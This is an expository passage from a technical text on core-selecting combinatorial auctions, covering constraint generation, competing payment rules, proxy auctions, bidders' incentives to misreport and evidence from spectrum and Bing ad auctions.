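The discounted bids are the personal package prices described earlier, so the outcome is in the core exactly when $z(\pi)$ equals the auctioneer's payoff, $\pi_0$. If $z(\pi)$ is larger, the auctioneer and the bidders who win at the discounted bids form a blocking coalition and could together gain $z(\pi) - \pi_0$.

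In the two-licence example with payments of 4 and 3, the discounted bids are 4, 3 and 10. The highest total is 10, but the auctioneer receives only 7, so the auctioneer and bidder 3 form a blocking coalition that could gain 3. Payments of 5.5 and 4.5 pass the test.

### Adding constraints only when a test fails

Day and Raghavan use this test to compute core payments. Their method, core constraint generation, keeps a short list of constraints and adds one each time a test fails. In the two-licence example, it works as follows:

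1. Find the efficient allocation, which gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, and the Vickrey payments, which are 4 and 3.
2. Test these payments. The auctioneer and bidder 3 block, because bidder 3 would pay 10.
3. Add the constraint $p_1 + p_2 \ge 10$.
4. Find the lowest total payment that satisfies the list, with each winner paying at least its Vickrey payment and at most its bid. The lowest total is 10. Several pairs of payments reach it, and a tie-breaking rule selects 5.5 and 4.5.
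5. Test again. No coalition blocks, so stop.

The auctioneer solves five allocation problems: one to find the winners, two that each leave out one winner to find the Vickrey payments, and two for the tests.

When a blocking coalition includes some of the winners, the new constraint applies only to the others. Let $W$ be the set of winners, $C$ the bidders in the blocking coalition, $p$ the payments that failed the test and $q$ the new payments. The constraint is

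$$\sum_{j \in W \setminus C} q_j \ \ge\ z(\pi) - \sum_{j \in W \cap C} p_j$$

Raising the payment of a winner inside the coalition would not help, because that winner would then raise their offer for the rival deal by the same amount.

Day and Raghavan's earlier example, in which three winners pay 10 each, needs two such constraints. The winners bid 20 each for one item. A fourth bidder offers 28 for the items of bidders 1 and 2, and a fifth offers 26 for those of bidders 1 and 3. The first test finds the block described earlier, worth $28 + 10 = 38$. The new constraint is $p_1 + p_2 \ge 28$, and the payments become 14, 14 and 10. The second test finds a block worth $26 + 14 = 40$, more than the auctioneer's 38, so the method adds $p_1 + p_3 \ge 26$. The payments are now 16, 12 and 10, and they pass the third test. A single payment can fall between rounds, as bidder 2's did from 14 to 12,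 but the total never falls.

The method always stops because there are finitely many constraints and payments equal to the full bids satisfy them all. The final payments have the lowest total of any in the core. The minimum total under some of the constraints is never higher than the minimum under all of them, so if the lowest-total payments that meet the constraints found so far pass the test, no core payments have a lower total.

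In practice, the auctioneer usually needs to add only a few constraints, though the worst case might require an enormous number. Day and Raghavan report fast results for auctions with up to 128 items and 500 bids in *Computing Core Payments in Combinatorial Auctions*. They also say that Ofcom, the British telecommunications regulator, had tested the method and planned to use it in spectrum auctions in 2008.

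### The case for the lowest total

Auctions that always select an outcome in the core for the reported bids are called core-selecting. Most of them minimise revenue within the core. Day and Raghavan's main argument for doing so is that it encourages honest bidding. They prove that a bidder can gain no more by misreporting its values than the difference between its payment and its Vickrey payment. The Vickrey payments don't depend on which core payments the auctioneer picks, so minimising the total payment also minimises the sum of these limits.

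They also argue that winners could undo a choice of payments whose total is above the minimum. Suppose that in the example with three winners, the auctioneer minimises the largest amount by which any winner's payment exceeds its Vickrey payment. The winners then pay 14, 14 and 12, a total of 40. They could secretly agree to bid so that they pay 16, 12 and 10, with bidders 2 and 3 each giving bidder 1 a unit of money. Their net payments would be 14, 13 and 11, so bidder 1 would lose nothing and the other two would each gain 1. But bidders 1 and 2 would then pay a net total of 27 for items that the fourth bidder would buy for 28. If the rule already minimises the total payment, the winners have no such saving to share.

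A public auctioneer may also have a political reason to keep payments as low as the core allows. Day and Raghavan quote an airline association as saying that auctions of airport landing slots should not aim to maximise what airlines pay. With the lowest core payments, only competition from other bidders has pushed prices up.

### Choosing among the cheapest core payments

In the two-licence example, any payments that add up to 10 have the lowest total, provided that bidder 1 pays between 4 and 7. Several rules pick a single point from this range:

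| Rule | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the Vickrey payments | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| Proportional to bids | 5.38 | 4.62 |
| Equal payments | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Nearest to Shapley payments | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Most equal payoffs | 5.50 | 4.50 |

The first of these is the most widely used. Day and Cramton's *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (2012) proposed it. From the core payments with the lowest total, the rule picks those closest in straight-line distance to the Vickrey payments. When only one constraint matters, it divides the shortfall equally, unless a winner's payment reaches its bid first. Here the Vickrey payments of 4 and 3 fall 3 short of the required 10, so each winner pays 1.5 more. The rule keeps payments close to the Vickrey payments, which reward honesty, and always gives exactly one answer. Day and Raghavan mention this uniqueness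 as an advantage of the version that Ofcom adopted. Spectrum regulators in countries including Australia, Canada and Switzerland have also used core-selecting auctions.

A proportional rule gives every winner the same percentage discount, so both winners in the example pay $10/13$ of their bids. Fritsch and colleagues prove that when each bidder wants only one package, a winner can never lower its payment under this rule by raising its bid. The same holds for the rule of equal payments, under which winners pay the same amount unless that is more than they bid. The nearest-to-Vickrey rule lacks this property in some larger auctions. But the proportional rule can make some winners pay more than necessary. In the example with three winners, each would pay 14, although bidder 3 could pay 12 without causing a block.

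Bosshard and Seuken study a rule based on the Shapley value, which gives each bidder the average of what it adds when the bidders join one at a time, over all possible orders. In the version that leaves the auctioneer out of the averaging, bidders 1 and 2 would receive 4.5 and 4, so they would pay 2.5 and 2. These payments fall 5.5 short of the required total, and splitting the shortfall equally raises them to 5.25 and 4.75. A winner's own bid usually has less influence on what it pays under this rule than under the nearest-to-Vickrey rule. If bidder 1 bids 6 instead of 7, its payment falls by 0.25, compared with 0.5 under the nearest-to-Vickrey rule. A winner whose bid is small relative to bidder 3's can have more influence under the Shapley-based rule. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* describes a search of 366 rules in 31 settings, which also found rules that outperformed the nearest-to-Vickrey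 rule.

Cheng, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Leximin Principle for Fair Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, reject minimizing the total payment as the first aim because it can leave a winner with no gain. In their example, the winners of items A, B and C each bid 2 for their item, while one loser bids 2 for AB and another bids 2 for BC. The lowest total payment that keeps out both losers is 2, with the winner of B paying its full bid and the other winners paying nothing. Cheng and colleagues instead make the smallest payoff among the winners as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Each winner then pays 1 and gains 1, and the auctioneer receives 3 rather than 2.

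Maniyar's most equal core split also counts the auctioneer's payoff, but Cheng and colleagues compare only the bidders' payoffs. In 300 simulated auctions, about 30% of winners gained nothing under the rules with the lowest total payment, compared with fewer than 2% under the equal rule. The equal rule reduced the bidders' total payoff by about 15% but raised the auctioneer's revenue by only 0.2%, because the bidders' gains were small relative to their payments.

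An auctioneer that knows something about the bidders beforehand can also raise the minimum payments. Suppose it knows that bidder 1 values licence A at 5 or more. Even if the value is only 5, the players could create 11 together, and bidder 2 receives 6, so bidder 1's minimum payment rises from 4 to $11 - 6 = 5$. Dividing the remaining shortfall of 2 equally gives payments of 6 and 4. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, prove that the cheapest core payments above such minimums also minimise the bidders' total possible gain from misreporting. Revenue stays at 10 here but rises from 41 to 43 in one of their examples. Computing the minimums typically took about 47 seconds in simulated auctions with 128 goods and 500 bids.

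### The ascending proxy auction

Ausubel and Milgrom's proxy auction reaches an outcome in the core through bidding. Each bidder reports its values to a proxy, usually a computer program, which bids on its behalf. In each round, the auctioneer provisionally accepts the combination of bids made so far that brings in the most money, with at most one bid from each bidder. The proxy of any bidder left out then makes the most profitable bid that it has not yet made. The auction ends when no proxy has a new bid that could earn its bidder a profit.

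A proxy in effect demands a payoff for its bidder and lowers the demand when the bidder is losing. In the two-licence example, the demands start at 7, 6 and 10 because the first bids are close to zero. Whenever bidder 3 is ahead, both small bidders are losing, so their proxies raise their bids together. Bidder 3's proxy stops at 10, when the small bidders have each bid about 5. The final payoffs are about 10 for the auctioneer, 2 for bidder 1, 1 for bidder 2 and zero for bidder 3.

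The outcome is in the core because the auctioneer always takes the best combination of bids. Its revenue in every round is at least what any group of bidders offers:

$$\pi_0 \ \ge\ w(\{0\} \cup L) - \sum_{i \in L} \pi_i \quad \text{for every set } L \text{ of bidders}$$

These are the core constraints, and they hold from the first round. At first, though, the players can't all have what they demand, because their demands add up to 23 and the licences can create only 13. The auction stops once every bidder that still demands a positive payoff is a winner, and the payoffs then add up to a total that the players can create. Constraint generation, by contrast, starts with payoffs that are possible but can be blocked, and changes them until no group can block.

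The proxy auction needs far more rounds than constraint generation. In an example that Day and Raghavan take from other researchers, four bidders compete for three items, and the two winners must pay at least 24 in total. The basic proxy auction took 3,100 rounds, each with its own allocation problem, and charged each winner 12.01. A version with a better starting point and changing bid increments took 15 rounds. Constraint generation adjusted the payments once, from the Vickrey payments of 8 and 0 to 16 and 8.

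The proxy auction can also end at payments other than the Vickrey payments, even when those are in the core. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a spectrum sale in which two bidders win together, and the Vickrey rule would charge one of them 20 and the other nothing. Early in the auction, both raise their bids to overtake rivals who want different combinations of licences. The larger winner later has to bid 20 to beat a direct competitor, and that bid alone would have beaten the other rivals too. But the smaller winner can't take back its earlier bids, so it is likely to pay something. Constraint generation tests the Vickrey payments first, so it would find that they are in the core and stop.

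### Raising payoffs from zero

Hartline and colleagues start at the opposite end of the core, where the winners pay their full bids and no bidder has a positive payoff. Their algorithm raises all the winners' payoffs at the same rate until some coalition is about to block. The payoffs of winners outside that coalition then stop rising, because a further rise would leave the coalition with too little. The other winners' payoffs keep rising until a coalition that excludes them is about to block. Computer scientists call this water-filling, because the payoffs rise together like water levels.

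In the two-licence example, the payoffs of bidders 1 and 2 rise to 1.5 each and stop there, because any further increase would let the auctioneer and bidder 3 block the outcome. Bidder 1 pays 5.5 and bidder 2 pays 4.5.

The winners' payoffs don't always stop rising at the same point. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, bidder 1 wins A with a bid of 60 and bidder 2 wins B with a bid of 100. Three other bidders lose, one bidding 60 for the pair, one bidding 20 for A and one bidding 20 for B. When both winners' payoffs reach 40, bidder 1 is paying 20 for A, which equals the losing bid for A, so its payoff stops there. Bidder 2's payoff continues to 60, where it pays 40 for B and the two payments add up to the losing bid of 60 for the pair.

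To find each stopping point, the algorithm tests a possible increase, then a larger or smaller one, halving the remaining range each time. At least one bidder stops at each stage, so there are at most $n$ stages. If $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm solves on the order of

$$n \log(n / \varepsilon)$$

allocation problems. The Vickrey auction needs $n + 1$. Constraint generation has no comparable guarantee.

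Hartline and colleagues ran their algorithm on the roughly 20,000 Bing auctions whose revenue results came up earlier. The auctions took place on one day in January 2018 and had seven advertisers on average, each with about 15 versions of its ad. The table compares the three payment rules on the same bids for different amounts of space, with revenue shown relative to the Vickrey rule with ten lines:

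| Lines of text available | Vickrey | Next advertiser's bid | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 (2.4 ms) | 1.25 (0.7 ms) | 1.96 (12.6 ms) |
| 20 | 1.14 (10.2 ms) | 1.72 (2.5 ms) | 2.32 (54.5 ms) |
| 35 | 1.18 (16.7 ms) | 2.05 (4.0 ms) | 2.45 (86.6 ms) |

Core payments took about five times as long to compute as Vickrey payments, but Hartline and colleagues considered this fast enough for a search engine. Core payments raised 57% more revenue than the industry rule with ten lines of text, but only 20% more with 35 lines.

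### Newer results on speed

The Bing times don't carry over to most package auctions, because a simple procedure can quickly find the best set of ads for Bing. Cheng and colleagues later compared the algorithms on six kinds of simulated auction, each with 64 goods and 1,000 bids. Hartline and colleagues' algorithm was slower than constraint generation in all six. In auctions for paths through a network, for example, it took 21.5 seconds on average, while constraint generation took 5.7. The algorithm has a good worst-case limit but evidently isn't fast in typical cases, probably because repeated halving requires many tests.

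Cheng and colleagues also raise payoffs together but replace the halving with an exact calculation. When a test fails, their algorithm uses the blocking coalition to calculate how far the payoffs can rise. In the two-licence example, bidder 3's bid of 10 leaves at most $13 - 10 = 3$ for the two winners, so each can gain 1.5. The algorithm also reuses constraints it found earlier. With $k$ winners, it solves at most $k(k+1)/2 + 1$ allocation problems, and its payments give the bidders exactly the most equal payoffs.

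This method was faster than constraint generation in all six kinds of auction, averaging 3.3 seconds for the network paths. In three of the six, it was also faster than computing the Vickrey payments. It was faster partly because it doesn't need those payments, which constraint generation starts from. An auctioneer who wants to use the nearest-to-Vickrey rule still has to compute them.

### When the solver can't find the best allocation

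All these methods depend on finding optimal allocations. For package bids in general, this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Day and Raghavan point out that finding a core outcome must be at least as hard, since any core outcome includes an optimal allocation. Modern solvers often manage large auctions anyway, but the auctioneer may have to stop one before it has finished. (With budget limits, even a perfect solver for this problem is not enough.)

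An unfinished test can miss a blocking coalition. Suppose the solver tests payments of 4 and 3 and stops after finding only the original allocation, worth 7 at the discounted bids. The auctioneer would wrongly conclude that the outcome is stable. But the test can't wrongly report a blocking coalition, because any allocation worth more than 7 at those bids identifies a group that could do better.

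If the solver gives an upper limit on the best total at the discounted bids, the auctioneer can still bound what any group could gain by blocking. For example, if the auctioneer receives 10 and the limit is 10.4, no group can gain more than 0.4.

A mistake in the original allocation is more serious. If the solver gives both licences to bidder 3, the allocation is inefficient, so no payment can make the outcome stable. Constraint generation would then add a constraint that no acceptable payment satisfies. *Compact bid languages and core-pricing in large multi-object auctions* (Goetzendorff, Bichler and colleagues, 2014) therefore develops ways to compute Vickrey and core payments when the auctioneer can't guarantee an optimal allocation, and applies them to television advertising, where a sale can involve hundreds of items.

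The discounts can make the allocation problem harder as well. Suppose a bidder offers 3 for A, 3 for B and 6 for both, and has a payoff of 2. Subtracting the payoff from each bid leaves 1, 1 and 4. The original bid for both goods equals the sum of the separate bids, but the discounted bid for both is 4, while the separate discounted bids sum to only 2. A solver that relies on bids adding up would no longer work for the test.

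Hartline and colleagues suggest limiting the auction to a set of allocations that the solver can search completely, such as those where all ads are the same size. Their algorithm then finds payments that no group can block with any allocation in that set. Advertisers who could do better with ads of different sizes might still have reason to complain, but the auctioneer can tell them in advance that it won't consider such allocations.

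## Stability when bidders may misreport their values

A core-selecting auction uses the bids to determine whether an outcome is in the core, because the auctioneer doesn't know what the licences are worth to each bidder. The core computed from the bids is the reported core, and the core computed from the true values is the true core. The two are the same when everybody bids honestly, but rules that guarantee an outcome in the reported core usually give at least one bidder a reason to misreport.

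In the two-licence example, bidders 1 and 2 pay 5.5 and 4.5 under the nearest-to-Vickrey rule if both bid honestly. Suppose bidder 1 instead reports a value of 6 for licence A, rather than 7. Its Vickrey payment stays at 4, while bidder 2's rises from 3 to 4. These payments are 2 short of the required 10, and the rule splits the shortfall equally, so each bidder pays 5. Bidder 1 saves 0.5, and bidder 2 pays 0.5 more. The outcome is still in the true core, because the payments still total 10.

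Bidder 2 can reason in the same way. If bidders 1 and 2 each report 4.9, their bids add up to 9.8, so bidder 3 wins the pair and pays 9.8. The outcome is stable for the reported values, since the auctioneer receives as much as bidders 1 and 2 appear willing to pay. It is unstable for the true values, because the auctioneer and bidders 1 and 2 receive 9.8 between them but could create 13, so they block. Total value falls from 13 to 10. Neither bid was foolish on its own, because 4.9 would have won a licence if the other small bidder had reported more than 5.1.

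### How much a bidder can gain by misreporting

Day and Raghavan's limit on the gain from misreporting implies that a bidder cannot earn more than its marginal contribution, whatever it reports. Day and Milgrom show that a bidder can always reach this limit by lowering its bid on every non-empty package by its marginal contribution. If bidder 1 lowers its bid for A by 3, to 4, and bidder 2 reports 6, their bids total 10, equal to bidder 3's bid. Bidder 1 then wins if the auctioneer breaks the tie in its favour, and pays 4.

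The most a bidder can gain by misreporting is therefore $m_i - \pi_i$, its marginal contribution minus its payoff from honest bidding. Day and Milgrom conclude that a core-selecting auction gives bidders the smallest incentives to misreport exactly when it always chooses a bidder-optimal split. "Smallest" means that no other core-selecting rule can reduce one bidder's possible gain without increasing another's. With payments of 5.5 and 4.5, bidders 1 and 2 could each gain up to 1.5. With payments of 4 and 6, bidder 1 has nothing to gain and bidder 2 could gain up to 3.

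These are limits on the largest possible gain, but small misreports can matter too. Goeree and Lien mention that Erdil and Klemperer proposed payment rules that weaken the incentive to shade a bid slightly, which means reporting a little less than the true value. Under the nearest-to-Vickrey rule, bidder 1 saves half of every unit it takes off its bid, as long as it still wins. If the winners instead split the required 10 equally, bidder 1 pays 5 whether it reports 7 or 6, so a small misreport gains nothing.

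### Bidding under several names

A company can also misreport who it is. Small bidders can pay less in a Vickrey auction than they would after a merger, so a single company may gain by pretending to be two bidders. If bidders 1 and 2 are really one company, it pays 10 for the pair when bidding under one name but only 7 when bidding under two names.

A company that ought to lose can do this as well. Suppose it values each licence at 4 and the pair at 8, less than bidder 3's 10. It enters under two names, and each bids 10 for one licence. Both win and neither pays anything, because either bid alone would have matched bidder 3's. In a core-selecting auction, the two names would together pay at least 10 for licences the company values at 8.

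Day and Milgrom prove that this protection is exactly what core selection provides. Take an auction that always chooses the allocation with the highest reported value, and let $T$ be any group of bidders that might belong to one owner. If the owner had entered a Vickrey auction under a single name, it would have received the group's marginal contribution. To make sure that several names never earn more, the auction must satisfy

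$$\sum_{i \in T} \pi_i \ \le\ w(N) - w(N \setminus T)$$

Since all the payoffs add up to $w(N)$, a group $T$ of names controlled by one bidder earns no more than that bidder's Vickrey payoff, $w(N) - w(N \setminus T)$, exactly when everyone outside $T$ together receives at least $w(N \setminus T)$. The auctioneer can't tell which names share an owner, so this condition has to hold for every group $T$, and these conditions are the core constraints. An efficient auction therefore prevents bidders from using false names to earn more than their Vickrey payoff if and only if it is core-selecting.

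The theorem doesn't require anyone to bid honestly, so it is one of the better arguments for testing reported values. It also covers cases other than fraud, such as when one company has contracts with, or stakes in, several bidders in the same auction. Day and Milgrom note that AT&T, T-Mobile, Sprint and other large companies have at times been in this position in US spectrum auctions.

### Equilibria when bidders know each other's values

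Suppose now that every bidder knows all the values. Given any bidder-optimal core split, each bidder can lower its bids on all non-empty packages by its payoff in that split. Day and Milgrom prove that these bids are a Nash equilibrium of every core-selecting auction and produce that split.

For the split $(10;\ 1.5,\ 1.5,\ 0)$, the reports are 5.5, 4.5 and 10. The small bidders' combined reports tie with bidder 3's, and Day and Milgrom assume that ties go to the truly efficient allocation. Real auctions can't break ties that way, but a slightly higher bid from either small bidder has almost the same effect. The winners must pay at least 10 in total, and each pays no more than it bid, so every core-selecting rule charges them 5.5 and 4.5.

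No one can do better by changing only their own bid. Bidder 1 loses if it bids less, and if it bids more it still has to pay at least $10 - 4.5 = 5.5$, because otherwise the auctioneer could sell to bidder 3. Bidder 3 would have to bid above 10 to win, and would pay at least 10 for licences worth 10 to it. The general proof is similar. In a bidder-optimal split, some group without bidder $i$ receives no more than it could create, since otherwise bidder $i$'s payoff could rise a little. At the lowered bids, that group can give the auctioneer all of $\pi_0$ without bidder $i$, so bidder $i$ can't lower its own payment any further.

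In these equilibria the bidders misreport their values, but the outcome is still in the true core. However, there are many such equilibria, and the bidders may aim for different ones. Reports of 4 and 6 from bidders 1 and 2 are also an equilibrium, and so are reports of 7 and 3. If bidder 1 reports 4, expecting the first, and bidder 2 reports 3, expecting the second, their reports total only 7 and bidder 3 wins. To coordinate, each bidder has to know the others' values and which split they have in mind, and competing companies are unlikely to know either.

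### Can a higher bid lower the revenue?

An auctioneer may have a chance to reject bidders after seeing the bids. In US spectrum auctions, for example, officials check the winners' qualifications in detail only after the bidding. If rejecting a bidder can raise revenue, the auctioneer has a reason to look for faults in its paperwork. Vickrey auctions have this problem, and Day and Milgrom argued that auctions which minimise revenue within the core don't. They wrote the lowest core revenue as

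$$\min_{\pi} \Big[ w(N) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big]$$

and reasoned that a higher bid can only raise $w(N)$ and tighten the constraints from smaller coalitions. But $w(N)$ also appears in the constraints. The bidders outside a coalition $S$ can receive at most $w(N) - w(S)$, and this limit rises with $w(N)$. One higher bid can relax several limits at once and let the bidders' total payoff rise by more than $w(N)$ does.

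Lamy (2010) corrected the claim in a comment on Day and Milgrom's paper, showing that with three or more goods, no auction that always picks a bidder-optimal core split can guarantee that higher bids never lower revenue. The guarantee holds with two goods, or when the coalition values are submodular.

The guarantee fails in the earlier auction, where three small bidders value A, B and C at 5 each and two large bidders offer 9 for AB and 9 for AC. The lowest core revenue is 13. If bidder 1's value for A rises from 5 to 9, bidder 1 can keep out both large bidders by paying 9 alone, so the lowest core revenue falls to 9.

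The auctioneer could then raise revenue from 9 to 14 by disqualifying bidder 1, the keenest bidder, although total value would fall from 19 to 14. Without bidder 1, the best allocation sells one of the pairs to a large bidder and the remaining licence to a small one, for a total value of 14. Another combination of bidders could create the same value, so every bidder is replaceable and the auctioneer receives all 14.

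### When values are private

Most bidders know their own values and have only a rough idea of the others'. Economists model this with a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder's strategy does best on average, given the other bidders' strategies and the probabilities of their values. Goeree and Lien prove that if an auction has an equilibrium whose outcome is always in the true core, it must give every participant the same payoff as the Vickrey auction. So if the Vickrey outcome is sometimes outside the core, no such auction exists.

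The proof combines three facts. First, an outcome in the true core is efficient, so the auction must allocate the goods as the Vickrey auction does. Second, a bidder can't receive more in the core than its marginal contribution, which is its Vickrey payoff. Third, payoff equivalence is a standard result about auctions with independent private values. If two auctions allocate the goods in the same way and give a payoff of zero to a bidder with no use for them, a bidder with any given value expects the same payoff in both.

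Payoff equivalence holds because bidders can imitate each other. A bidder who values a licence at 7 could bid as if its value were 6.9. It would win as often as a bidder whose value is 6.9 and gain 0.1 more each time it won. To prevent this, the auction must make a bidder's expected payoff rise with its value at a rate equal to its chance of winning. The allocation determines that chance, so it also determines expected payoffs.

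Bidder $i$'s payoff is therefore never above its Vickrey payoff, yet equal to it on average:

$$\pi_i \le m_i \ \text{ in every case}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\pi_i] = \mathbb{E}[m_i]$$

Both can be true only if $\pi_i = m_i$ with probability one. In the two-licence example, bidders 1 and 2 can receive at most 3 in total in the core, but their Vickrey payoffs add up to 6. An auction that gives them at least 3 less than their Vickrey payoffs here would have to make up the difference when the values are different, but bidder $i$'s payoff in the core never exceeds $m_i$.

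Economists already knew that the Vickrey auction is the only efficient auction in which bidding honestly is best whatever the others do. Goeree and Lien's theorem is stronger in one respect, since it also rules out auctions that reach the core through bidders shading their bids. It even restricts auctions of substitutes. In the earlier sale of two identical items, a common price of 8 was in the core, and so were the Vickrey payments of 8 and 1. But no auction can reach common prices that differ from the Vickrey payments in equilibrium for all possible values.

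The theorem covers what an auction can do for every set of values, so it does not show how often a given rule's outcome falls outside the true core, or by how much. It also assumes that the bidders' values are statistically independent.

### How far bidders shade their bids

To measure the harm from misreporting, Goeree and Lien solve a model of the two-licence auction under the nearest-to-Vickrey rule. Each small bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the large bidder's anywhere between 0 and 2. The large bidder bids honestly because it pays the sum of the small bids when it wins.

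A small bidder with value $v$ who bids $b$ has to weigh two effects of bidding slightly more. It wins a little more often, and gains $v - b$ each time the increase makes the difference. But it also pays half of the increase in cases where it would have won anyway and the large bidder's value is above $b$. With these distributions, the two effects balance when

$$v - b = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}[\text{the other small bidder's bid}]$$

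So every small bidder shades its bid by the same amount, $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.17), or bids zero if its value is smaller than that. A small bidder bids less when it expects its partner to bid more.

With all values multiplied by ten, the two-licence example is one possible draw from this model. Bidder 1 bids 5.28 instead of 7, and bidder 2 bids 4.28 instead of 6. Their total of 9.57 is less than bidder 3's bid of 10, so bidder 3 gets both licences and the outcome is outside the true core.

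The auction was designed to raise revenue and put outcomes in the core, but here it does worse on both than the Vickrey auction it was meant to replace. Averaged over all values, it achieves 91% of the Vickrey auction's revenue and 98% of its total value. Its outcomes are also 26% further from the true core, measured by the sum of the squared shortfalls of all the coalitions that could block.

### Correlated values

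Ausubel and Baranov (2010), in *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information*, use the same model but let the small bidders' values move together. With some probability the two values are identical, and otherwise they are independent. The bidders don't know which case they are in. Ausubel and Baranov consider correlation likely in spectrum auctions, where two regional companies may plan to use the same technology in different places. The table gives average revenue and, in brackets, how often the truly efficient allocation results:

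| Payment rule | Independent values | Identical half the time | Always identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | 0.583 (100%) | 0.542 (100%) | 0.500 (100%) |
| Proxy auction | 0.536 (87%) | 0.585 (93%) | 0.667 (100%) |
| Nearest to Vickrey | 0.533 (84%) | 0.520 (84%) | 0.519 (83%) |
| Winners pay their bids | 0.547 (88%) | 0.541 (90%) | 0.541 (90%) |

The 84% for the nearest-to-Vickrey rule with independent values and Goeree and Lien's 98% are for the same equilibrium. The goods go to the wrong bidders in about one auction in six, but this happens mostly when the competing values are close, so little value is lost.

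The proxy auction improves because of how it divides the payment. Two small bidders who win each pay half of the large bidder's bid. If half is more than one of them bid, that bidder pays its own bid and the other pays the rest. A winning small bidder's own bid can therefore affect its payment only if it is the smaller of the two. With independent values, a small bidder whose value is below 0.37 bids zero and hopes the other bids enough for both to win, while one with a high value bids close to its true value. In the scaled-up two-licence example, bidders 1 and 2 would bid 6.43 and 4.89, win, and pay 5.11 and 4.89, which is in the true core.

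If the two values are always identical, each small bidder expects the other to bid the same as it does. Bidding less would make it the lower bidder and risk losing the licence, so both bid honestly and the outcome is always in the true core. This doesn't contradict Goeree and Lien's theorem, which assumes independent values. There is also another equilibrium, in which one small bidder bids honestly and the other bids zero.

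Vickrey revenue falls as correlation rises, because a Vickrey auction earns least when both small bidders have high values. The revenue ranking of the auctions also depends on how strong the small bidders are. When Ausubel and Baranov make high values more common among the small bidders, both the proxy auction and the nearest-to-Vickrey rule raise more revenue than Vickrey at every level of correlation. When low values are more common, Vickrey's advantage grows. Shading gets worse when licences and small bidders are added so that three or more small bidders must together outbid the large one.

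Ausubel and Baranov conclude that policymakers may have good reasons to choose a core-selecting auction. Their numbers support this more clearly for the proxy auction than for the nearest-to-Vickrey rule, which regulators adopted. In the table, the nearest-to-Vickrey rule raises less revenue than Vickrey even when the values are identical half the time, and only slightly more when they are always identical.

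### Bids on goods that a bidder doesn't want

In these models, each bidder can bid only on the package it wants. Bosshard and Seuken (2020), in *The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions*, drop that restriction. They construct auctions where, in every equilibrium, at least one bidder bids on goods worthless to it, both when winners pay their bids and under the nearest-to-Vickrey rule.

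Such a bid can work as a conditional offer. Suppose winners pay their bids, and bidder 1 values A at 10 and has no use for B. It faces one of two situations but doesn't know which. In the first, a rival bids 8 for A and nobody bids for B. In the second, the rival bids 2 for A and another bidder bids 7 for B. Bidder 1 bids 3 for A alone and 9 for A and B together.

In the first situation, bidder 1's bid of 9 for the pair beats the rival's 8, so bidder 1 gets A and gains 1. In the second, selling A to bidder 1 for 3 and B to the other bidder for 7 brings in 10, which is more than 9, and bidder 1 gains 7. No single bid for A could achieve both results, because a bid high enough to win in the first situation would be higher than necessary in the second.

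The auctioneer has chosen the best combination of bids each time, and the outcome is in the reported core. But if someone in the first situation had bid 0.5 for B, bidder 1 would still have won both goods, and B would have gone to the only bidder with no use for it. Bosshard and Seuken prove that in the worst case, a bidder who wants a single good may have to bid on exponentially many packages to do as well as possible. When bidders know each other's bids, Day and Milgrom's uniformly lowered bids are always good enough, so the need to bid on extra packages comes entirely from uncertainty about what others will bid.

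The opposite error is probably more common in large auctions because, as Day and Milgrom acknowledge, bidders can't realistically value every package once there are ten or more goods. A package without a bid has no effect on the reported core, even if it would have been part of the best deal.

### Evidence from experiments and real auctions

Equilibrium models assume that bidders calculate how much to shade their bids, but real people may not. Heczko, Kittsteiner and Ott, in *The Performance of Core-Selecting Auctions*, ran laboratory auctions in which participants had private values. Core-selecting and Vickrey auctions reached the efficient allocation about equally often, but the core-selecting auctions produced more revenue and more outcomes in the core. This advantage was especially clear when values were independent, the case in which Vickrey auctions do better in Goeree and Lien's model.

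The result is a serious problem for the pessimistic prediction, but not for the theorem, which is about equilibrium. Bidders in a laboratory may shade their bids less than an equilibrium requires, or bid badly in the Vickrey auction. A telecommunications company that pays consultants for months of preparation might bid closer to what the theory predicts.

Field evidence is harder to interpret, because researchers see bids and not values. In the US incentive auction, 38 low Vickrey outcomes were outside the core computed from the bids. Those bids are reasonable evidence of true values, because honest bidding is each bidder's best choice within a Vickrey stage. In a core-selecting auction, bidders have reasons to bid below their values, and the rules guarantee that every outcome is in the core computed from the bids. Researchers therefore can't tell from the published results how often the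 outcomes are outside the core computed from true values.

### When bidders can also sell

Rostek and Yoder show that when some participants are sellers, as in the incentive auction, an auction with outcomes in the true core must still give the same results as the Vickrey auction. But we can no longer use the familiar test of whether goods are substitutes to determine whether such an auction is possible.

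A small example shows why. The auctioneer has one licence, and bidder 1 already owns an identical one, which it values at 4. Bidders 2, 3 and 4 want one licence each and value it at 10, 10 and 8. Giving the two licences to bidders 2 and 3 is efficient. Under the Vickrey rule, each pays 8, the value bidder 4 loses. Bidder 1 receives 10, because without its licence either bidder 2 or bidder 3 would miss out on a licence worth 10. The auctioneer keeps $8 + 8 - 10 = 6$.

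The auctioneer and bidder 2 then have $6 + 2 = 8$ between them. They could create 10 by trading the auctioneer's own licence, so they block the outcome. It is therefore outside the core, even though there is only one kind of good, nobody needs two licences and revenue is positive. If bidder 1 had valued its licence at 10, as the keenest buyers do, it would have kept it. The auctioneer would then have sold its own licence for 10, and the outcome would have been in the core.

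Rostek and Yoder study goods that can be divided into any quantities and find that the main obstacle to core selection is differences among the bidders. If the bidders value extra units very differently before the auction, most of the gains come from trade among them, and core selection fails. If they start out alike and see the goods as substitutes in similar ways, most of the gains come from what the auctioneer adds, and core selection is possible.

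An auction can succeed even when bidders see the goods as complements. If bidders want spectrum in Chicago and New York together, the auctioneer could sell one licence that covers both cities and a separate right to swap some Chicago spectrum for New York spectrum. If bidders treat these products as substitutes and each buys non-negative amounts of both, the auction works like an ordinary sale of substitutes. This is awkward for policy, since governments hold reallocation auctions mainly when the current owners aren't the ones who value the goods most.

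### What the auctioneer knows beforehand

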